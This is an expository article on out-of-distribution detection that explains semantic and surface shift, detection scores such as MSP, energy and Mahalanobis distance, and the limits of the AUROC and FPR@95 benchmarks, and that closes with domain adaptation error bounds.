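# Semantic domain shift in out-of-distribution detection: what the benchmarks measure and what they miss

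## What is out-of-distribution detection and how is it scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs to a machine-learning model that come from a different source than its training data. For example, an image classifier trained on photos of cats and dogs gives each photo one probability for "cat" and one for "dog", and the two always add up to one. If a user uploads a photo of an airplane, the classifier still has to answer "cat" or "dog", and it can give that answer a high probability. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, and explain that the airplane needs only some of the features that separate cats from dogs to get a high probability, even if it looks like neither. An OOD detector is an additional check, often a small calculation on top of the classifier, that should flag the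 airplane before anyone acts on the answer.

Whether an input is in or out of distribution depends on the chosen reference distribution, which in practice is usually the training data. Inputs from the reference distribution are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other distribution are OOD. The airplane photo is OOD for the cat-and-dog classifier but ID for a model that sorts aircraft by type.

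### How data can shift

Each example in a classification dataset pairs an input x, such as an image or a text, with a label y. The joint distribution p(x,y) assigns a probability to every possible pair. Developers usually assume that the pairs a model meets in use come from the same p(x,y) as the pairs in training, and distribution shift is any departure from that assumption. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

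p(x,y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, p(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input, p(y) is how common each label is, and p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs with a given label. In the classic kinds of shift, one factor in a pair changes while the other stays fixed, where the pairs are p(x) with p(y|x) and p(y) with p(x|y).

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photos and tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the pixels are very different. Examples in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) include a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, a faulty camera that blurs pictures, and more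 fog than the designers planned for.

Under label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1% of patients have the disease, but one week the model suddenly predicts it for 5% of patients. Under label shift, more patients have pneumonia, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray. Covariate shift, which assumes p(y|x) is fixed, would not describe this outbreak, because a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia during an epidemic than at other times.

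The remaining classic kind of shift is concept shift, where p(y|x) changes because people use the labels differently. Dive into Deep Learning gives the examples of soft drink names, which vary across regions of the United States, and diagnostic criteria for mental illness. It also gives a limiting case in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats", while the pictures stay the same. Pure concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, so an OOD detector that looks only at inputs cannot detect it.

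The airplane doesn't quite fit any of these. Label shift comes closest, but the method of Lipton and colleagues requires every class in the new data to have appeared in training, and "airplane" never did. OOD researchers call the arrival of new classes semantic shift. More generally, a semantic shift changes the content that determines the correct label or answer, so what counts as semantic depends on the task. A surface shift changes features that don't affect the correct label or answer, such as style, length, language or image quality. A single input can show both, as a cartoon of an airplane would. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as two separate axes, with a bicycle that a system has no category for on the semantic axis and familiar objects at night on the other.

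Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. Much OOD research calls surface shift "covariate shift", and some text research calls it "background shift". This loose use of "covariate shift" doesn't match the strict one. Suppose the share of dogs among the uploaded photos rises from half to nine tenths. Each photo's correct label stays the same, so p(y|x) is unchanged and this is covariate shift in the strict sense (and also label shift), even though the style and quality of the photos haven't changed. Surveys also disagree. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, use "concept shift" and "semantic shift" as synonyms, while Hodge and colleagues classify both label shift and concept shift as semantic. It helps to check a paper's definitions before comparing results.

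### A score and a threshold

Most detectors use a formula to compute a single number for each input, called the anomaly score. They flag inputs that score above a threshold and accept the rest. Many papers flip the sign so that familiar inputs get high scores, which makes no substantive difference but confuses readers.

Developers rarely have a sample of the strange inputs they are worried about, so they tend to set the threshold using ID data alone. For example, *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) sets it so that a large fraction of ID inputs pass. This fixes the detector's false alarm rate on ordinary inputs, but developers can't know how many OOD inputs it will catch until some arrive.

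The simplest score comes straight from the classifier's output. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logits z₁, z₂ and so on, and a function called softmax converts these into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The maximum softmax probability, or MSP, is the largest of them:

MSP(x) = maxₖ pₖ

A low MSP marks the input as suspicious. The MSP depends only on how far the top class's logit exceeds the others. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier gives one photo logits of 10 for cat and 5 for dog, and another photo 2 for cat and −3 for dog. The gap is 5 for both photos, so the MSP is 0.993 for both, although the raw evidence for "cat" is far stronger in the first.

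Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score to keep that lost information. Leaving out an optional scaling constant (the "temperature"), it is

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

and a high value is suspicious. For the two photos just described, the energies are about −10.0 and −2.0, so the photo with weak evidence now stands out. The two scores have an exact connection: the logarithm of the MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. Adding that logit back cancels out much of the difference between strong and weak evidence. Liu and colleagues show the same thing happening in a real network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. One CIFAR-10 image and one image from SVHN, a collection of house-number photos, got top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, which are practically the same. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

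Both scores are still in use. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that MSP remained highly competitive despite newer methods, and *TriScore* (2026) uses energy as one of its components. Some classes get larger logits than others on ID data whatever the input, so *TriScore* corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit before computing the energy.

The Mahalanobis distance looks one step earlier in the network. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the feature vector f(x), meaning the list of activations in the layer just before the logits. From the training data they compute the mean feature vector μₖ of each class, plus one matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that records how much the features vary around those means. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest class mean:

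M(x) = minₖ (f(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μₖ)

The Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by its normal spread. A deviation of 2 units counts as 1 along a direction where the training features typically vary by 2, and as 400 along a direction where they typically vary by 0.1. So the score responds to feature values that are rare in training, even if they hardly affect the classifier's choice between its classes. In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 versus SVHN test, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, MSP detected 32% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis distance detected 55%. Slightly adjusting the input image and combining distances from several layers raised the Mahalanobis figure to 96%.

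For text there is a score that needs no classifier at all. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens, the perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. High values mean surprising text, and the surprise can come from anywhere: an unfamiliar subject, rare words, odd grammar, a different register. Dividing by n is important because the raw probability of a text shrinks with every added word, so without it long texts would look strange merely for being long. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reports that raw sentence probability was indeed highly sensitive to length. (The formula in that paper lacks the minus sign, so there a high value means familiar text.)

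### The standard test

The usual way of testing such scores goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They used one score, MSP, to predict both whether a trained classifier would get an input wrong and whether the input came from a different distribution than the training data.

To test whether a score can detect inputs from a different distribution, researchers train a classifier on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and mix that dataset's test images, which serve as the ID inputs, with images from another dataset. They then compute the score for every image and measure how well it separates the two sources. Hendrycks and Gimpel used SUN, a dataset of scene photographs, as the second source and measured separation by AUROC, on which 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. MSP reached 95% at distinguishing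 CIFAR-10 from SUN, and 93% at distinguishing correctly classified CIFAR-10 images from misclassified ones. The paper was appealing because a single score that takes little computation did well at both tasks.

They also ran tests on data other than photos. They gave product reviews to a classifier of movie reviews, held back five of twenty newsgroup topics from a text classifier, and gave a speech recogniser audio that had street noise or was in Chinese. When they gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. That is far too high as a measure of confidence, but the top probability still worked tolerably well as a detection score, with an AUROC of 90%, because it was usually even higher for real digits.

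These tests score a detector on whether it flags inputs from the foreign dataset and passes those from the home dataset, regardless of whether the classifier's own answer was right. This makes no difference for the airplane, because both available answers are wrong. It might matter for the product reviews, since a classifier that has learned to recognise praise for films can presumably recognise some praise for cameras. Hendrycks and Gimpel found a similar case in speech recognition. One of their models made errors on 29.7% of audio frames in the ordinary test set and 30.4% in the distorted audio, so the distortion hardly affected its accuracy. An extra module they trained for detection still picked out the distorted audio with an average AUROC of 97%, against 80% for MSP. They considered this useful in itself, though it is clearly a different task from catching mistakes.

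*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the stricter protocol that later work settled on, in which one dataset serves as ID, several others serve as OOD, and no class may appear in both. Its usual example is CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD. Open-set recognition, a neighbouring field, instead splits a single dataset by class, for instance by training on six of the ten digits and testing on all ten. Yang and colleagues regard the two as the same problem with different benchmarking conventions. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) likewise complain in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that these fields developed separately despite having so much in common. Researchers also distinguish near OOD data, which closely resemble the ID data, from far OOD data, which hardly resemble them at all. For a classifier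 of cats and trucks, dogs would be near OOD and house numbers would be far OOD.

The ban on shared classes reflects a view about what detectors are for. According to Yang and colleagues, most of the field wants a classifier to handle surface shifts and to decline only when the class is new, so it should label a cartoon cat "cat" rather than flag it. They allow exceptions in fields such as medical imaging, where a cautious developer may want the model to refuse any input that differs from the training data in any respect. Their broader definition, that OOD detection should find the inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize", covers both policies. The developer therefore has to decide which inputs the detector should flag, and no benchmark can settle that in advance.

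### AUROC by hand, FPR@95 and the trouble with rare inputs

AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID input. Suppose three ID inputs have anomaly scores of 1, 2 and 4, and three OOD inputs have scores of 3, 5 and 6. Pairing each OOD input with each ID input gives nine pairs. The OOD score of 3 is higher than two of the ID scores, and the OOD scores of 5 and 6 are each higher than all three. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89. A tie would count as half a pair, as *In or Out?* (2023) explains.

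The name, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", comes from a second way to compute the same number. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs flagged by mistake as the threshold is lowered from its highest value. In the toy case, the detector catches two of the three OOD inputs before its first false alarm and the third after it. The area under the resulting stepped curve is (2/3 × 1/3) + (1 × 2/3), which is again 8/9.

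AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if the 6 became a 600. It also averages over every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use, so researchers usually report a second figure for one particular threshold. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as normal when the threshold keeps 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. "FPR" stands for false positive rate, which confuses people because "positive" here means in-distribution. A false positive is therefore an airplane accepted as normal, not a cat flagged as OOD. The text paper *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* uses a similar-looking measure, FAR95, which is instead the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones.

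The two measures can rank detection scores differently. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on CIFAR-10, average FPR@95 over six OOD datasets improved from 51% to 33%, while average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On one of the six, a set of texture photos, FPR@95 improved from 59% to 53% but AUROC worsened from 88.5% to 85.2%. Which score detects textures better therefore depends on the threshold to be used.

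Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are. For example, a system might receive 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. Its detector has an FPR@95 of 60% and uses the threshold that keeps 95% of ID inputs.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| ID inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All inputs | 535 | 9,465 | 10,000 |

The detector catches 40 of the 100 OOD inputs and raises 495 false alarms. Only 7.5% of its 535 alarms are correct, so a person checking them would go through about thirteen to find one real case. Even a detector with an FPR@95 of zero, which would catch all 100 OOD inputs, would raise the same 495 false alarms, because the threshold is set to flag 5% of ID inputs. Just 17% of its alarms would be correct. On an even mix of 5,000 OOD and 5,000 ID inputs, the original detector catches 2,000 and raises 250 false alarms, so 89% of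 its alarms are correct, even though its AUROC and FPR@95 are the same in both settings.

Test sets tend to be closer to the even mix, or to have an even larger share of OOD inputs. In the CIFAR-10 and SUN test of Hendrycks and Gimpel, two thirds of the images were OOD. They saw the problem and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on the share of alarms that are right. Two of their tests had nearly the same AUROC but very different AUPRs. An image test in which 73% of inputs were OOD had an AUROC of 91% and an AUPR of 96%, while a news test in which 4.5% were OOD had an AUROC of 92% and an AUPR of 56%.

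Researchers still often ignore how rare OOD inputs can be. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), an influential early follow-up, defined a "detection error" that assumes ID and OOD inputs are equally common. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) makes the same assumption for its detection error, which it reports alongside AUROC and FPR@95. These measures are fine for ranking detectors on a fixed test. Predicting how likely an alarm is to be correct in use also requires an estimate of how often OOD inputs occur, which a benchmark can't supply.

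### From unfamiliar to unreliable

People want OOD detectors mainly for safety. Hodge and colleagues explain that safety claims for an autonomous vehicle hold only in the conditions its engineers specified. A Chinese traffic sign is outside those conditions for a car built for European roads, so the car must detect the sign and either hand over control or fall back on a safe manoeuvre. Hendrycks and Gimpel open their paper by warning that classifiers tend to fail when the training and test distributions differ, often silently, with high confidence in a wrong answer.

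A detector that picks out new topics does not necessarily pick out unreliable answers, though much of the field assumes it does. The reasoning is that a new topic is unfamiliar to the model, and the model handles unfamiliar inputs badly. This holds for the airplane, where the new topic guarantees a wrong answer. But a movie-review classifier may still classify a camera review correctly, so an AUROC of 95% at telling the two kinds of review apart doesn't measure how many camera reviews the classifier got wrong.

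## When does a change of topic count as a change of meaning?

Whether a change of topic counts as a change of meaning depends on the classifier's task. For a classifier trained on movie reviews to decide whether the writer was pleased, a camera review is a surface shift, because the correct answer is still "positive" or "negative". The same review would be a semantic shift for a classifier that sorts reviews by product and has no "camera" class.

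Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, make the same point with a photo of a kitchen that has a bed in the middle. A scene classifier should treat the photo as an anomaly, but an object classifier should answer "bed". They argue that wanting the object classifier to be less sure because of the kitchen amounts to wanting a biased model. They consider OOD detection too broad to be meaningful without a specified context.

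### Semantic and background features

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a formal version of this distinction while trying to detect unknown bacteria from their DNA. They trained a model on DNA sequences from known bacteria to assign each sequence a probability. They expected unknown bacteria to get low probabilities, but the AUROC was only 0.63. The probabilities depended heavily on GC-content, the percentage of DNA bases that are G or C, so GC-content alone could give an unknown bacterium a higher probability than a known one.

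They therefore treated each input x as having a background part x_B, which follows general statistics such as GC-content, and a semantic part x_S, which contains patterns specific to the reference data. They assumed the two parts are independent:

p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S)

To isolate the semantic part, they trained a second model on randomly mutated copies of the training sequences. The mutations break up the specific patterns but largely preserve the background statistics. Dividing the first model's probability by the second's cancels the background's contribution, as long as both models learned it equally well.

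*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* applies this split to text and ties it to the label y. It divides the features of a text into semantic features φ_s and background features φ_b, which satisfy three conditions:

p(x) = p(φ_s) · p(φ_b)

p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b)

p(φ_s | y) ≠ p(φ_s)

The first condition makes the two sets of features independent of each other. The second makes the background features independent of the label, and the third makes the semantic features statistically dependent on it. The paper's example is a move from film reviews on IMDB to book reviews on GoodReads. Words of praise such as "best" and "beautifully" stay roughly the same, while "movie" is replaced by "book". This is a surface shift for a sentiment classifier but a semantic shift for a subject classifier, because "movie" and "book" are semantic features when the label is the subject.

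The split also predicts which detectors will notice which shifts. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_b | y) · p(φ_s | y) · p(y) ∝ p(φ_s | y) · p(y)

The background factor drops out because it is the same for every label. An ideal classifier's probabilities, and so its MSP, would not change with the background. Perplexity is based on p(x), which contains both factors, so a change in either would affect it.

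### Where the split breaks down

Both papers present the clean split as a simplification, and Ren and colleagues add that dividing a real input into its two parts isn't always easy. Sometimes it is impossible. Turney, in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002), points out that "unpredictable" can be praise for a film's plot but a complaint about a car's steering. Suppose a sentiment classifier has 100 training reviews, and the only informative word in each is "unpredictable" or "predictable":

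| | Film reviews | Car reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "Unpredictable" | 30, all positive | 20, all negative |
| "Predictable" | 30, all negative | 20, all positive |

The subject seems to be a background feature. Films make up 60% of all reviews and 60% of the positive ones (30 of 50), so the label carries no information about the subject. The word qualifies as a semantic feature, because "unpredictable" appears in 50% of all reviews but 60% of the positive ones. The word is also independent of the subject, since each word appears in half of the film reviews and half of the car reviews. All three conditions hold, but whether "unpredictable" is good or bad depends entirely on the subject, the supposed background feature.

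The first step in the use of Bayes' rule above fails because it requires the two sets of features to be independent within each label, not just overall. Among the positive reviews here, "unpredictable" occurs only with films. A classifier trained only on the film reviews would get every car review wrong, even though the change from film to car reviews counts as a background shift.

Real reviews are less extreme, but Turney found a milder version of the problem. The method scored two-word phrases by whether they tend to occur near "excellent" or near "poor" on the web, then averaged the scores over each review. It classified 84% of car reviews correctly but only 66% of film reviews. It rated one five-star review of *The Matrix* as negative. That review included the phrase "more evil", which the reviewer meant as a compliment to a character. Turney explained that a car with good parts is usually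 a good car, whereas a good film can contain unpleasant events. Modern language models use far more context than this method did, but the example still shows that the subject of a text can affect what its evaluative words mean.

Backgrounds can also correlate with the label, which violates the second condition. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds and varied how often the scenery matched the bird. When it matched 50% of the time, water was independent of the label and therefore a background feature. At 90%, water predicted the label well, so it would count as a semantic feature under the conditions, even though the birds were no different.

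Ming and colleagues then tested the classifiers on scenes of water or land that contained neither kind of bird. With the energy score, average FPR@95 rose from 60% at the lower matching rate to 74% at the higher one. Results varied widely across four training runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The classifiers clearly relied on the scenery, though, since they labelled an average of 94% of the water scenes "waterbird".

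One can treat water as a surface feature by defining semantic features as the content that determines the correct label, rather than anything that correlates with it. Someone then has to decide what determines the label, and they can't do that from correlations in the training data alone.

### A classifier of dogs and vehicles meets a cat

Comparing lists of class labels seems simpler than sorting features. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, defines semantic shift as training and test data having no labels in common. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) defines it as the true label not being one the model can predict. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, however, does not require new classes. It counts a set of film reviews as a semantic shift because people had edited them just enough to reverse the verdict, although "positive"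 and "negative" were both familiar labels.

Even for new classes, the labels may not give a clear answer. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, imagine showing a cat to a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. If the labels are read narrowly, the cat is a new class. But the classifier could equally well have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat belongs to a familiar class and only its appearance is new. They call this a "semantically-grounded covariate shift".

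The class names can't settle which of these readings is right, because an ordinary classifier never uses them. In training, "dog" and "vehicle" are just class 1 and class 2. If the developers rename class 1 "animal", the network's weights and the cat's anomaly score stay the same, but flagging the cat, which was correct before, is now a false alarm.

*Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) deals with the same limit in concept shift. Unlabelled images alone can't reveal a new labelling rule, so its proposed method also uses the revised definitions and a few examples labelled under them.

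The classifier may have learned something cruder than "animal against vehicle". Ahmed and Courville consider training data with only one kind of furry animal. A classifier can do well on such data by learning the texture of fur and ignoring shape, but it would then fail to flag a differently shaped furry animal as new. If the dog classifier took this shortcut, it might accept the cat as a dog and flag a hairless dog as new.

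Large label sets have the same problem. ImageNet-1K, a widely used set of photos in 1,000 classes, includes "ice cream", while the larger ImageNet-21K also has "frozen dessert". A photo labelled "frozen dessert" may well show ice cream, even though ImageNet-1K doesn't have that label. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built their own dataset, they read the known classes as broadly as they could while keeping them distinct. Under that rule, "dog" becomes "animal", so the cat drops out of the test. This is a sensible way to avoid disputed cases, but the developers of a pet-identification app can't use it to decide whether their detector should flag cats.

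### The semantic difference space

Long, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, base their definition on what the training labels lead a classifier to learn. In the simplest version, the inputs of each class i form a round cloud (a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction) around a centre μᵢ. The semantic difference space S contains every direction that can be built from differences between the centres of the k classes:

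S = span{μ₁ − μ₂, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ}

All directions perpendicular to S form the covariate space. With k classes, S has at most k − 1 dimensions, so for dogs and vehicles it has only one, the line from the average dog to the average vehicle. A cat can stand out only by its position along that line.

According to Long and colleagues, training makes a linear classifier ignore the covariate space. All classes have the same average along any direction in that space, so a weight on that direction doesn't help to tell them apart. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrinks the weight towards zero. Each training step multiplies the squared weight by at most (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. The proof assumes that the classifier predicts all classes equally often on average, and that raising an input with a positive weight for a class tends to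 raise that class's probability.

Once these weights have vanished, two input distributions whose centres differ only in the covariate space produce the same output distribution, so no score computed from the outputs can distinguish them. A second theorem extends the idea to nonlinear models, where sensitivity to covariate features shrinks as the training loss approaches zero. But the theorem assumes that input features are independent, which is false when waterbirds usually appear over water. Long and colleagues call it a conceptual extension rather than a complete account of how deep networks train.

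They first checked the linear theory on synthetic data with four dimensions, two of them in S. MSP had an AUROC of 50% to 52% on new classes that matched a known class within S, however far they were from that class in the other two dimensions. Its AUROC was 78% to 80% on new classes that differed from the known classes within S.

A test on real images used DomainNet, which contains the same kinds of object in several styles, such as photos, paintings and clip art. One network was trained to name the object and another, on the same images, to name the style. For new kinds of object in familiar styles, MSP had an AUROC of 75% with the object network and 51% with the style network. For familiar objects in a new style, clip art, the figures were 53% and 85%. Because the images were the same and only the labels differed, this is good evidence that the training task affects which changes a detector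 can pick up.

Other styles fit the theory less neatly. With quick line drawings as the new style, MSP reached 80% even with the object network, whose training did not require it to learn about style. Long and colleagues explain that the drawings also differ greatly within the object network's semantic difference space, and that network classified only 14% of the drawn objects correctly, compared with 62% in clip art. This explanation is plausible, but it means that nobody can tell from the labels in advance what S contains. With infographics as the new style, three of the ten detection methods did better with the object network than with the style network, contrary to the general pattern.

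A further experiment is more relevant to the cat. Long and colleagues trained one network on 100 dog breeds merged into a single "dog" class, alongside 99 other classes, and a second network on the 100 breeds as separate classes. Both then had to distinguish familiar breeds from 26 new ones. None of 15 detection methods got an AUROC above 53% with the merged class, while most exceeded 70% with separate breeds. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since only the first network also trained on things other than dogs, but the result is what one would expect if a network that learns "dog" as one category discards the differences between breeds.

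### Which benchmarks are too easy or impossible?

Long and colleagues also designed a probe to check whether existing benchmarks are reasonable. They freeze a trained network and fit a linear classifier to its features, using half of the OOD images and an equal number of ID images. The probe's AUROC measures how well those features can separate the two sources. The probe has a large advantage over ordinary detectors, which get no OOD examples to learn from.

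The results below use a network trained on ImageNet-1K. The last three datasets contain only ImageNet-1K classes.

| Test dataset | Contents | Probe AUROC | Best of ten detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Nature photos | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| Textures | Surface patterns | 99.3% | 97.5% |
| SSB-hard | New classes similar to known ones | 96.8% | 77.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photos | 66.5% | 58.9% |
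| ImageNet-C | Artificially corrupted photos | 98.7% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic renditions | 96.4% | 88.5% |

Long and colleagues consider iNaturalist and Textures too easy to help much in comparing strong detectors. They recommend more work on SSB-hard, where the features contain a clear difference that current detectors mostly miss. They find ImageNet-V2 nearly undetectable, which is reassuring because it contains no new classes and a detector of semantic shift should accept it.

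ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R pose a problem for the theory because the probe separates both from ordinary photos almost perfectly, even though their labels are unchanged. Long and colleagues suggest that training may have brought unintended factors into the semantic difference space. Another possible explanation is that the features retain information about image quality and style that the classifier hardly uses but the probe detects. Under either explanation, a high probe score doesn't establish that two datasets differ in meaning.

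### Should a test excuse what a model cannot see?

Long and colleagues recommend that benchmarks use OOD data that differ from the reference mainly within the semantic difference space. They consider a new breed of dog acceptable OOD data for a model trained on ImageNet-1K, which has over a hundred breed labels, but inappropriate for one trained on CIFAR-10, where "dog" is a single class. This rule has the advantage of not penalizing a detection formula for the absence of information that the network has discarded.

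But users still need that information. Ahmed and Courville want online diagnosis tools to recognise a new disease instead of assigning it to a known subtype. If the training labels were too coarse, the new disease could lie outside the semantic difference space, and the rule would remove it from the test as unfair. The problem is worse for the waterbird classifier, because the more it relies on water, the less an empty lake differs from a waterbird in the features it uses, and the easier it becomes to excuse the mistake. Li and colleagues treat this kind of failure to detect the difference as a fault in classifier-based detectors, not as a reason to make the test easier.

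The blindness may also be avoidable. Long and colleagues treat the labels as fixed by the model's main task, but their dog experiment suggests that finer labels can make new breeds detectable. Their theorem also applies only to scores computed from the classifier's output. A separate model of p(x), like the one Ren and colleagues used for bacteria, may detect differences that don't affect that output.

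The semantic difference space helps explain why a detector fails, but it is a poor standard for what a detector should find. That standard has to come from the task. If a new disease matters to the patient, missing it is a failure, even if no formula applied to that classifier could have caught it.

### What a benchmark has to specify

In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* (2022), Farquhar and Gal warn that because the term "out-of-distribution" is ambiguous, people can believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when their progress holds only in limited cases. They offer a template for describing the scope of the shifts a study considers. For a benchmark of semantic shift, that description needs to include at least the task, the label set and the reference distribution.

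The task determines which changes affect the correct answer, so book reviews can be routine input for one classifier and a new class for another. The label set has to specify what each label covers, including whether "dog" covers a sketch of a dog or a breed that was missing from training. It should also specify how to treat mixtures. Ahmed and Courville suggest that a classifier trained only on lions and tigers should split its confidence evenly between the two when given an image of a liger, the offspring of a lion and a tiger.

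Whether an input is OOD depends on the reference distribution, even when the task and labels stay the same. A book review is OOD for a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews but ID for one trained on film and book reviews. The reference distribution also determines which shortcuts a model can learn, such as using water in the background to identify waterbirds.

In the cat example, the designers could state that the task is to identify dogs and vehicles, that "dog" covers every breed and no other species, and that the reference data are the training photos. The cat is then a semantic shift, and a detector that accepts it as a dog makes an error.

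## Does a change of topic mean the model will do worse?

A developer can ask whether a detector's alarm predicts errors on single inputs or across a whole population of inputs, such as all reviews from a new website. For a population, the harm is how far the model's average accuracy falls below its average accuracy on the reference data.

The case for distrusting predictions on unfamiliar inputs is strongest when the true class is not among the model's possible answers, because every answer is then wrong. We can know this from the list of labels, without testing the model. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of ordinary inputs right, and a tenth of its inputs start to come from new classes. Its accuracy drops to 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%, and extra training on the old classes cannot raise it above 90%. Benchmarks whose ID and OOD data share no classes test this situation, so a detector avoids an error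 each time it catches an OOD input.

But the error is certain because the label is missing, not because the topic is new. A movie-review classifier still has the right labels for camera reviews, and its accuracy on them could be lower than on movie reviews, the same, or even higher if people write more bluntly about cameras. Finding out which requires evidence about the classifier and the new reviews.

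### An upper bound on the error

Domain adaptation is the study of models trained on one population (the source) and used on another (the target). Its best-known theoretical result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, and limits how large the target error can be. For a classifier h, in the notation of *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), the bound is

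ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + β

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the classifier's error rates on the source and the target. The best joint error, β, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of the same type can reach.

The divergence d(S,T) measures how much of a difference classifiers of that type can detect between the two populations. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) defines it by comparing how often two such classifiers disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair of classifiers, so half of it is always between 0 and 1.

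To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest sum of source and target errors, and call that sum β. Wherever h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on the target. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d higher than their rate of disagreement on the source. On the source they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. The target error of h is therefore at most ε_S(h) + ½ d + β.

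Suppose the source error is 5%, the divergence is 0.6 and the best joint error is 4%. The target error is then at most 5% + 30% + 4% = 39%. The actual error could be 39%, 5% or 2%, because the divergence comes from the pair of classifiers with the largest gap, and the deployed model and h* may hardly disagree anywhere.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes how to estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, which is close to what an OOD benchmark measures. If a classifier of a suitable type separates them perfectly, half the divergence is 1 and the upper bound on target error is at least 100%, which holds for any model on any data. So a near-perfect detection score removes the guarantee that the model will do well, but it isn't evidence that the model will do badly. Ben-David and colleagues asked when a source-trained classifier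 can be expected to perform well on the target, and their bound answers that question. It can't be used to infer a high error from a high divergence.

A small divergence doesn't guarantee that the model will do well on the target either. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that if the best joint error, β, is too large, a source-trained classifier can never be approximately correct on the target. Measuring β requires target labels, which an OOD detector doesn't have.

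### A large harmless shift and an invisible harmful one

Suppose a website adds the line "Posted from our mobile app" to every review. A detector that looks for this line can separate new reviews from old ones with an AUROC of 1. If the sentiment classifier gives the line no weight and the reviews haven't otherwise changed, its accuracy stays the same. The bound is still above 100%, because other classifiers of the same type could respond to the line. For example, one could always answer "positive" while another answers "negative" only when the line is present. These two would agree on every old review and disagree on every new one.

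The opposite case is pure concept shift, where p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays fixed. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of monitoring methods, gives the example of updated clinical guidelines that assign different labels to the same patients. Suppose a model diagnoses a condition whenever blood pressure is above 140, exactly as the guideline requires. If the guideline then lowers the cutoff to 130, and 15% of patients fall between the two values, the model's error immediately rises from 0% to 15%.

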